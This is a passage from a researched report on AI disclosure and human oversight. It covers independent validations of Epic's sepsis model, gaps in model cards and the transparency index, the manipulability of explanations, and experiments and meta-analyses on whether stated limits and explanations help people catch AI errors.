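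Epic's figures for the new version have held up. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90. The researchers got Epic's own figures from a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees, although hundreds of hospitals use the software.

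The AUC still doesn't show what share of alarms are false, which a nurse would notice first. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copies its neighbour's threshold may get far more alarms than it expects, or miss far more cases.

Comparing products is no easier. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts against three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. If a rival company advertises 0.92, a buyer can't tell which product is better without knowing which definition each company used.

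Customers have also been slow to react, and a published figure puts little pressure on a provider whose customers don't act on it. By August 2025, four years after the first critical study, 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first version, even though the second did better at every site and threshold that Wong and colleagues tested. They note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

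### How complete are disclosures?

Epic gave its customers a figure, but many developers disclose less. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. More than half of the models on the site had no card. Of the existing cards, 74.3% had a section on how the developer trained the model, but only 17.4% had one on its limitations and 15.4% had one on its evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

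Effort does not seem to be the main obstacle. One of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models. Developers presumably find it less pleasant to write about limitations than about training, and they must first have looked for limitations.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in a more recent sample of 100 cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20% addressed how to interpret the model.

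Large developers have more staff to write documents and more reasons to be careful about what goes into them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the researchers changed the questions and set stricter standards for several of them. But the share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Regardless of how the index was scored, Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google published its report for Gemini 2.5 late, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

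The answers about testing matter most for control over performance.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts with which outsiders can repeat those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, done before release and published with it | 4 |
| A risk test that outsiders can repeat | 1 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| How far its training data overlap with the test questions | 0 |

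A model may do well on a test because it saw the questions during training, so the last row casts some doubt on the first. Wan and colleagues attribute the pattern to incentives, because good capability results help sell a model and a published risk may help someone sue. The index also records only whether a company disclosed something, so a company could score 100 even if everything it disclosed were wrong.

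Regulated products are not much better documented in public. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale. The average was 3.3, and more than half of the summaries gave no performance figure. The FDA sees more than the summaries and may have checked what they leave out, but a hospital choosing between two devices has to rely on the agency's review.

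### When the explainer has something to lose

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that providers can slant a technical explanation, just as they can a document, even though software produces it. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as an engineer debugging her own model, from adversarial ones, where the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposed interests. For example, a bank that has refused a loan wants the refusal to stand, while the applicant wants grounds to challenge it. The law mostly demands explanations in adversarial settings.

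Their argument is based on the lack of a single correct explanation for a complex model's output. The explanation depends on the method and its settings, which the provider usually chooses, and the applicant has nothing to compare it with. The provider can therefore choose an explanation that makes the system look better than it is. An examiner with enough access to catch this could skip the explanation and test the system directly, for example by checking whether it treats men and women with the same finances equally.

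*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) provides evidence for the first step. Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six common explanation methods to the same predictions and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to decide which method to trust.

As with the two rankings of inputs for bicycle rentals, methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. This can happen even when a model is simple enough to work out on paper. Suppose a risk score adds 4 points for each degree of fever and 1 point for each breath per minute above normal, and a patient has one degree of fever and is taking ten extra breaths per minute. If a method measures how much the score would change with one more unit of each input, fever ranks first, by 4 points to 1. If it measures how many points each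 input contributed, breathing ranks first, by 10 points to 4.

A regulator could respond to Bordt and colleagues' concern by prescribing the explanation method, as accounting rules do for company profits. Every provider would then answer the same question, which would make explanations comparable and leave less room for choice. But prescribing a method would not make it faithful, and providers would have a reason to build models that look good under it. Chung and colleagues worry that legal thresholds will replace scientific standards in this way. CERRE's report observes that the GDPR's transparency duties can similarly turn into formal box-ticking.

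The argument is also weaker for global explanations that consist of test results, because an auditor with the data can check a claim such as "The score is wrong for 40% of dialysis patients" by recomputing it. Providers and deployers also share some interests, such as keeping patients alive. Their interests diverge most before the sale and after an accident, which is also when people most want to read the disclosure.

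### What would make disclosure more reliable?

Rudin's proposal to use readable models would deal with much of the problem that Bordt and colleagues describe, because recipients could read the model itself. But the first Epic model was already fairly readable. It was a logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted inputs, and customers could see the formula. An attentive reader might have noticed that antibiotics were an input, but nobody could have worked out the AUC in Michigan from the formula. The second version combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to read, and it performed better everywhere. The trees may not be the reason, because Epic changed the definition of sepsis and the local training at the same time.

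Independent testing exposed the weakness. The Michigan team did not need Epic's cooperation, because their hospital held the scores and the patients' records. But they could test the model only after it had been running on real patients, and many small hospitals have no one to do the analysis. Dutta and colleagues used a safer design, in which the model scored every patient in the background for more than five months and clinicians never saw the results. The hospitals could therefore see how the model performed before anyone relied on it. The design also kept the alerts from influencing the treatment that the researchers used to decide who had sepsis.

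Outsiders without such records depend on how much access they can get. An auditor of a hiring tool usually cannot find out how the rejected applicants would have performed, and may not even have the scores. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand the documentation, the training and test data, and in some cases the source code. In a case like Epic's, the data would be more useful than the code, because the problem was how the developer had labelled and timed the outcomes. Outsiders also need the skills to use deep access. In the audits of language models, tools for looking inside the model often added little.

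The law can also punish false statements. Under the AI Act, a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to an authority's request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover. This should deter companies from making up information, but it is not clear that it would have applied to Epic's figure, which was accurate by its own definition. Liability can even reduce disclosure if companies decide it is safer not to publish their risk tests.

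A better rule also penalizes providers that don't disclose. Chung and colleagues expected strong pressure from a proposed AI Liability Directive, under which courts would sometimes have presumed that an AI system caused the harm, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, provides some of that pressure. If a maker fails to hand over relevant evidence when ordered by a court, the court presumes that the product was defective.

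### Trade secrets and security

Providers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. A rival could copy a training method that cost millions to develop. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat their computing resources as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data. A bank that published its fraud detector's exact rules would help fraudsters evade it.

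These reasons justify less secrecy than companies practise. IBM has stayed in business after answering 95 of the 100 questions, though it may have less to protect because it gives away its model's weights and sells mainly to other firms. Eight of the 13 companies described how they guard their models against theft, one of the most sensitive subjects in the index. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

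Epic could have disclosed most of what its customers needed without helping a competitor build the model. This includes the definition of sepsis, the point at which Epic stopped counting scores, and the results at each test hospital. The information might have helped a competitor's sales staff, but disclosure is supposed to have that effect.

The conflict is sharper for a system that people try to evade, such as the fraud detector. The bank can publish error rates, including how many honest customers the detector blocks, and show the rules only to an auditor bound to confidentiality. The public then has to trust the auditor, so it matters who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether the auditor may publish a bad result.

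## Do people supervise a system better when they are told its limits?

A provider may find out where its system fails and describe this honestly in the instructions for use. The overseer then has to recognise those cases and judge them better than the system would.

### What a disclosed limit is worth

Suppose a system makes errors on 100 of 1,000 patients, and 80 of those errors are among the 120 patients on dialysis. The provider discloses this, so the overseer accepts the system's output for the other 880 patients and judges the 120 herself. She is right 80% of the time, so she makes 24 errors. The system makes 20 errors on the other patients, and the total falls from 100 to 44.

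| What the overseer does | Her errors | System's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every output | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Judges every case herself | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Takes over the 120 dialysis patients | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Takes over 120 patients, only half of them on dialysis | 24 | 59 | 83 |
| Takes over 120 patients at random | 24 | 88 | 112 |

The overseer is less accurate than the system overall, but she helps because she is right for 96 of the dialysis patients and the system is right for only 40.

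The last row shows the result if the disclosed trait doesn't predict the system's errors, perhaps because the system did worse on dialysis patients in the provider's test hospital but not in this one. The 120 patients are then no different from a random sample. The system would have made 12 errors on them and she makes 24, so the warning raises total errors to 112. The row above it might describe a vague warning that leads her to pick the wrong patient half the time.

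The example assumes that she judges dialysis patients as accurately as she judges other patients, but patients who are difficult for the software may be difficult for her too. She should take over a group only if her error rate in that group is lower than the system's. The provider can tell her the system's rate, but the hospital has to measure hers.

### Error boundaries that people can learn

The error boundary in this example is easy to use because it depends on one fact that the ward staff already know. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied what makes a boundary harder to learn. They call a boundary parsimonious if a short rule describes it. "Young patients with low blood pressure" is shorter than "young patients with low blood pressure and old patients with high blood pressure". They call a boundary stochastic if the rule does not perfectly separate errors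 from right answers. This can happen even when the system behaves consistently, because two patients who look identical to a doctor may differ in something that only the system takes into account.

In the experiments, crowd workers played a game in which they inspected objects on an assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin. A worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that computed the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, so workers could expect to gain from accepting only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. They could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by using the results of each round to learn when Marvin failed.

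For one worker, the AI system, Marvin, failed on small circles. She first learned to reject its answers on small red circles, was then surprised when it also failed on small blue ones, and made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds. Across the experiments, which had 25 workers in each condition, people earned less when Marvin's failures followed a rule with two parts, such as "red squares and small circles", than when the rule had one. They also earned less when the objects had more visible features.

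Random errors harmed the workers' choices more when they occurred on both sides of the boundary. When Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule, but never about other objects, the workers' choices still improved over time. When it was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, the share of workers who chose well stayed close to half. Real systems nearly always make some errors on both sides, though often at a lower rate. For example, the system in the dialysis example fails for 2.3% of the other patients.

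The game probably makes learning look easier than it is on a hospital ward. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who tried and failed. The workers also found out the right answer within seconds, while a nurse may wait a day to find out whether a patient deteriorates. Telling her the rule saves her from having to learn it by trial and error, but if it is hard to learn from experience, she will probably also find it hard to remember from a manual.

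### When an update moves the boundary

Suppose the provider improves its system, and the new version makes only 60 errors in 1,000 cases, spread evenly across all patients. About 7 of those errors involve dialysis patients. If the overseer keeps taking over those patients, she makes 24 errors and the system makes 53 on the rest, for a total of 77, compared with 44 before the update. If she learns about the change and accepts every output, the total is 60, still more than 44. The ward had fewer errors with the old, less accurate system because she knew where to find its errors and could correct them.

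Bansal and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments, an update that made the AI more accurate could make the human and the AI together perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short paper on the same work, therefore argues that developers should keep updates compatible with what users expect. It proposes measuring this by the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

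This share can be high even when an update causes serious problems. In the example, the old version was right for 900 patients, and the new one could be right for 867 of them, or 96%. The 33 it would get wrong are outside the dialysis group, so the overseer has learned not to check them. A provider should therefore tell overseers which kinds of cases the system now handles less reliably, as well as how much overall accuracy has improved.

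Bansal and colleagues also advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if people can predict its errors more easily. This is good advice for a system with an attentive overseer. If the overseer accepts every output, the hospital gets the old system's 100 errors instead of the new one's 60.

### Telling people where a system fails

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports a direct test of disclosure with 225 people recruited online. Each person did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers with warnings about the AI's weak spots.

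Each participant judged 30 cases. The researchers scripted the AI to answer 19 of 20 ordinary cases correctly, but only 3 of 10 cases from two problem groups. In the review task, these groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The warnings appeared on the ten problem cases, with wording such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". This disclosure was unusually easy to use because participants did not have to remember the system's limits or recognise which cases they applied to.

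People who had the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone, by between 6 and 22 percentage points on the review task and between 0 and 16 on the bird task. The difference was not significant for satellite images, which people working alone already labelled correctly about 90% of the time. But an overseer already has the AI, so the more relevant comparison is between people who saw the warnings and people who saw only the AI's answers. The overall difference between those two groups was not significant in any task. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

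Warnings helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People could tell the red-bellied and red-headed species apart quite well on their own, but the AI often confused them. People did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers, but warnings restored their accuracy. The woodpecker warning was especially useful because it named the two species the AI confused, so people knew which alternative to consider.

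The warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the problem reviews. People working alone were right about only 56% of all reviews, so many of them probably had no better answer than the AI's. But they could have used the warnings without any skill at judging reviews, because a review is either real or fake. If the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A person who reversed the AI's answer on every flagged review and accepted the rest would have been right on 26 of the 30. The AI was right on 22, and participants averaged fewer than that.

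Cabrera and colleagues also believe that warnings led people to rely more on the AI in cases without a warning. That would be sensible, since a list of weak spots implies that the system is better elsewhere. But the evidence is weak, because the significant differences they report for these cases are in comparison with people who had no AI. The warnings did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so a hospital could not learn from a satisfaction survey whether its warnings work.

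### Training overseers on examples

Software can attach a warning to a case only if it can detect the trait that calls for one. Overseers have to learn to recognise other limits themselves. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes a short course that teaches this. Participants worked through nine examples chosen to show where the AI was better or worse than they were. For each example, they gave their own answer or deferred to the AI, and then saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two similar examples. They then wrote a sentence to remind themselves when to defer in future.

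*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that only half of the participants had accurately described the AI's strong and weak areas. These participants performed significantly better on the task. The course may explain the difference, but careful people may also be better at both finding the pattern and answering the questions.

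Mozannar and colleagues therefore used software to find the pattern instead of asking people to find it. The software searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should rely on it. A language model then describes each group and revises the description after seeing counterexamples. For example, it first described one group of images as highways at night, then added that the highways were empty after seeing a night-time street full of cars that was not in the group.

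Each group becomes a lesson. The trainee tries one case and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then reads the group's description, the accuracy of people and the AI on it, and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong. The researchers call this onboarding.

Crowd workers had to say whether a blurred street photograph contained a traffic light. The AI was right 78% of the time and people 72%. Onboarding, which taught workers the AI's limits, significantly increased their accuracy when working with the AI, by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. This is the best evidence here that teaching people a real system's limits makes their decisions more accurate.

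The training also included a card of facts about the AI, and part of it shows that a provider can easily disclose a limit that nobody can use. According to the card, the AI was 90% accurate for images with more than five traffic lights, 86% for images with none, and 62% for images with one to four. A trainee would want to take over the last group, but to identify those images she must first find out whether there is a traffic light, which is the question she needs help with. The card's figure for images without cars, 83%, is easier to use because she can usually see whether there are cars.

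Onboarding had no effect in a second experiment, where people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5. Showing people the recommendations during the task without training them first made their answers worse. The model was right 69% of the time, and the researchers had included subjects in which it was especially strong or weak to give people something to learn. Onboarding may have had no effect because the subject of a question was too rough a guide to whether the model's answer was right, or because people knew too little about the model's weak subjects to improve on its answers.

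These results may not carry over to current language models, which answer far more exam questions correctly. An overseer of a better model has fewer errors to catch, and there may be few recognisable groups of cases where she outperforms it. Researchers also do not yet know which kinds of error people can learn to anticipate. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

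People who know a system's limits can sometimes prevent an error instead of correcting it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers planted faults in the AI that controlled the player's side. One fault made the AI stop attacking when there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemies out of that quarter and then use the AI safely. Similarly, a nurse who knows that a loose sensor produces wrong scores can reattach it before reading the score.

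### Telling people how accurate a system is

The simplest limit to disclose is an overall accuracy figure, which the AI Act requires in the instructions for use. A figure of 90% can help a hospital decide whether to use a system, but it does not help the overseer decide which outputs to reject. If she responds by deciding the cases of 120 randomly chosen patients herself, the result is the 112 errors in the last row of the table.

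Telling people how accurate a system is affects how much they trust it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments with laypeople. They measured trust by how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's, and by asking them. Trust depended on both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed, and what they observed could change the effect of the stated figure. Relying on observed accuracy is reasonable when the provider's figure comes from another hospital, but an overseer who sees only a few dozen results may be misled by a lucky or unlucky run.

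Some people may not know how to interpret an accuracy figure given as a percentage. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tried using analogies to make such figures clearer. Familiar analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but they did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or make better decisions with it.

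Stating a system's accuracy can also make people more forgiving of its mistakes. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021), participants ran a virtual lemonade stand for real money and could take advice on how many cups to make. After several days of perfect advice, the adviser recommended ten cups on a day when nobody wanted any. Fewer people took its advice the next day, but the drop was smaller among people whose adviser had listed the data it used or claimed "90 percent certainty".

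People were right to keep following the adviser in this game, because its advice became accurate again. On a hospital ward, the first bad failure might mean that the system doesn't work for the patients there. The experiment measured whether people kept taking the advice, so it does not show whether the accuracy statement helped anyone spot bad advice.

### Telling people how a system works

These disclosures all concern how often or where a system fails, whereas many global explanations, such as the list of weights in a simple formula, describe how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see the formula also see when it goes wrong, in a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants.

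In one study, participants saw models that made identical predictions but were presented differently. Some models used few inputs and others many. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw a black box. Since the predictions were the same, any difference in participants' decisions must have come from what they saw of the model.

People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, so they had understood it. But they were no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it than people who could not. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them.

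This result counts against the hope that transparency alone makes overseers more effective. The experiments varied only how much of the model people could see, and they were large enough to detect fairly small effects. They do not refute Rudin's case for readable models, which also rests on what developers and independent experts can find when they study a model at length. Someone making one prediction after another has much less time to ask whether the formula suits each case.

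A formula also leaves out most of what an overseer needs to know. She may see that a risk score adds 4 points for each degree of fever, but she can't tell that the score fails for dialysis patients, because the formula doesn't include what happens to them. The provider can find this out by comparing those patients' scores with their outcomes, and then tell her in one sentence.

### Do people understand global explanations?

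The participants who saw a small, clear model could at least predict its output. Other studies suggest that people often fail to understand longer explanations without realising it. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) showed 49 people explanations of a system that predicts heart disease. A local explanation gave only the rule that applied to a patient, while a global explanation listed all the rules that lead to a prediction of high risk and stated which one the patient met.

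Participants rated their understanding of how the model would behave for another patient. They also marked which facts about a patient the model used. The error score is the share of facts they marked wrongly.

| Explanation | Rated understanding, from 0 to 1 | Error score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Local, small tree | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Local, larger tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Global, small tree | 0.72 | 0.19 |
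| Global, larger tree | 0.74 | 0.30 |

People gave the highest ratings to the explanation they understood worst. Error scores differed significantly between explanations, but ratings did not. Much of the misunderstanding came from confusing different cholesterol measurements and from rules containing the words "even if". At least 16 of the 49 people strongly preferred global explanations, although they made more errors with them.

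The scoring may explain some of the errors. For a global explanation, the correct answer included every fact used anywhere in the tree, so a person who marked only the facts in the patient's own rule lost points. Most participants were also under 30 and had no medical reason to care about the answer. Even so, the decision trees had at most ten endpoints, which makes them far simpler than most systems that need an explanation.

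People with professional training can also struggle to understand explanations of a system. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), legal experts examined several explanations of an automated credit system, including some that used SHAP. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand, and the explanations lacked information they wanted. The sample is tiny, but the participants work on AI and the law, so a bank's customers would probably find the same explanations even harder to understand.

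The "illusion of explanatory depth" is people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) reports this illusion in people without technical training who used SHAP explanations of single outputs to work out how a whole model behaved. The researchers studied 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers online. Participants became less confident that they understood the model once the researchers examined their understanding.

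A hospital that asks its nurses whether they understand the risk score will therefore get an overly favourable answer. It would learn more by giving them a few new patients' records and asking them to predict each score. It should also ask which scores they would distrust, because participants in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could predict a simple model's output and still miss its worst mistakes.

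## Do explanations of single outputs help people catch errors?

A nurse may know that the risk score is often wrong for dialysis patients, but she still has to decide whether it is wrong for the one she is treating. A local explanation, which lists the reasons for a single output, might help because she can compare the listed reasons with what she sees at the bedside. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether such explanations improve people's decisions. Most measured the accuracy of those decisions rather than how many of the AI's errors people caught.

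### How researchers measure reliance

In the simplest experiments, researchers show people a case together with the AI's answer, record their decisions, and count it as overreliance when someone accepts a wrong answer. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) object in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that this method cannot separate the AI's influence from coincidence, because someone who gives the same wrong answer as the AI might have given it anyway.

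In many experiments, people answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for such experiments.

switching rate = wrong first answers that people correct by following the AI ÷ all cases in which they start out wrong and the AI is right

firmness rate = right first answers that people keep against the AI's advice ÷ all cases in which they start out right and the AI is wrong

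Schemmer calls these "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". A person who accepts every output has a switching rate of 100% and a firmness rate of 0%, and a person who ignores the AI has the reverse. Appropriate reliance would mean 100% on both.

Schemmer and colleagues used the rates to test explanations that show which features mattered most for an output. According to Casolin and colleagues, these explanations raised the switching rate but made no significant difference to the firmness rate. This means the explanations helped people accept right advice, but there was no clear sign that they helped people resist wrong advice.

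The three-step design may overstate how well people catch the AI's errors. Someone who has just committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's, but a nurse may see the AI's score before she has formed her own view.

Measuring how much people rely on an AI requires watching what they do, not just asking them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people's own ratings of their reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

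### How accuracy can rise while oversight gets worse

Suppose a person judges 100 yes-or-no cases with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them. When she sees only the AI's answers, she accepts 75% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. When the AI also gives its reasons, she accepts 90% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones.

| What she sees | Right answers accepted, out of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | Errors caught | Correct decisions |
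|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answers | 60 | 8 | 12 | 72 |
| AI's answers with explanations | 72 | 13 | 7 | 79 |

With explanations, she makes seven more correct decisions but catches five fewer errors. If the hospital only wanted accuracy, it could use the AI alone and get 80 correct decisions. It presumably kept her to catch errors, and the explanations have made her worse at that.

Her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has hardly changed. Her score falls from 0.93 to 0.90 on signal detection theory's usual measure of sensitivity, where 0 means she cannot tell them apart. The explanations have mainly changed her response bias, so she accepts more right answers and more wrong ones.

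Whether this raises or lowers accuracy depends on how good the AI is.

change in accuracy = share of AI answers that are right × rise in acceptance of right answers − share that are wrong × rise in acceptance of wrong answers

In the example, this is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 25, or 7 percentage points. If the AI were right only half the time, the same explanations would lower accuracy by 5 points. They would have no net effect on accuracy if the AI were right 62.5% of the time. Researchers often choose how accurate the AI in their experiment is, so two teams could test equally persuasive explanations and publish opposite results.

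Whether the explanations help also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With them, she overrules 12 fewer right answers but misses 5 more errors, so they do more harm than good if missing an error is more than 2.4 times as bad as overruling a right answer. That is often the case on a hospital ward, where a missed error can leave a patient untreated.

The two rates show the same pattern if we know how she would have answered alone. Suppose she would have been right on 56 of the 80 cases the AI gets right and 14 of the 20 it gets wrong, and that she never drops an answer that the AI agrees with. The explanations then raise her switching rate from 17% (4 of 24) to 67% (16 of 24) and lower her firmness rate from 86% (12 of 14) to 50% (7 of 14).

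Even the firmness rate overstates how well she guards against the AI's errors, because it leaves out the six cases in which she and the AI make the same mistake. With explanations, she catches only 35% of the AI's errors.

### What the pooled experiments show about accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. It includes only experiments that gave different people different kinds of support, showed the explanations during the task, and scored each decision as right or wrong. Each result is given as a standardised difference, the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

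People who had an AI with explanations did much better than people who had no help, by 0.52 standard deviations across about 4,589 participants. But most of this benefit came from the AI's answers. Compared with the AI's advice alone, explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If individual scores typically vary by about 10 percentage points, that is roughly one more correct decision in 100. The seven extra correct decisions in the example above would be an unusually large effect.

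The true gain may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is higher if, for example, researchers drop many participants from the analysis or do not say how they assigned people to groups.

| Risk of bias | Gain from adding explanations to AI advice |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. It also made no significant difference whether the explanations listed important features, showed similar cases, or described what would have changed the AI's answer.

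The estimate has barely changed as the evidence has grown. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered nine articles and found a gain of 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) covered 14 papers and found a gain of 0.09, which was not quite significant. The 2026 result is significant because its interval is narrower. This pattern should discourage anyone who hoped that more research would reveal a large average benefit.

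These figures don't show whether explanations help people catch errors, because the analyses pooled only accuracy. We would expect a small gain in accuracy if explanations made people slightly better at spotting mistakes, but also if they made people accept more outputs, right or wrong, from AIs that are usually right.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, by 0.64 on a similar scale, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

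The averages combine cases with opposite results. When the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, but when people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. The experiments by Cabrera and colleagues on disclosed weak spots include an example of each. In the task with fake hotel reviews, the AI was better than people, and the combination did worse than the AI alone. In the bird task, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

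This is awkward for oversight, because organisations tend to buy an AI when it is better than their staff. But a person can still catch errors when the combination is less accurate than the AI alone, as in the worked example. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

Explanations made no significant difference to how well humans and AI performed together, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both. Their evidence on explanations is weaker than Haag's because he compared people with and without explanations on the same tasks, while they compared experiments that also differed in many other ways. They again measured overall performance, so explanations could have changed which errors people caught without affecting the result.

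### When accepting everything is not the best strategy

Early experiments on explanations often used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants. In one, people working alone correctly spotted 51% of deceptive reviews, the AI spotted 87%, and people helped by the AI spotted 75%. Anything that made participants accept more of the AI's answers would have improved their accuracy, whether or not they understood it.

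In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues designed a fairer test. They recruited 1,626 people online and gave each person one of three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive or negative, deciding the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). They picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for reviews and 65% for the logic questions. On the review tasks, they also paid a bonus that nobody could earn by accepting all of the AI's answers.

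The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, such as "62.7%". Other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. For the logic questions, they were short arguments written by a human expert.

People and the AI did better together than either did alone on all three tasks, but the explanations did not help. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation in the form of highlighted words.

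Overall accuracy hardly changed because two effects cancelled out. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. The worked example has the same pattern, but with a larger change in overall accuracy.

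Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly by themselves, so the AI's mistakes were easy to see. Bansal and colleagues think participants may have noticed obvious blunders early on and trusted the AI less afterwards.

The confidence score alone was a good guide to the AI's errors. In each review task, the AI got 8 of the 50 reviews wrong, and 7 of those 8 were in the half where it was less confident. A person who double-checked only that half would have looked at nearly all the errors. To show a benefit, explanations had to improve on this, and they might have looked better against an AI that gave no confidence score.

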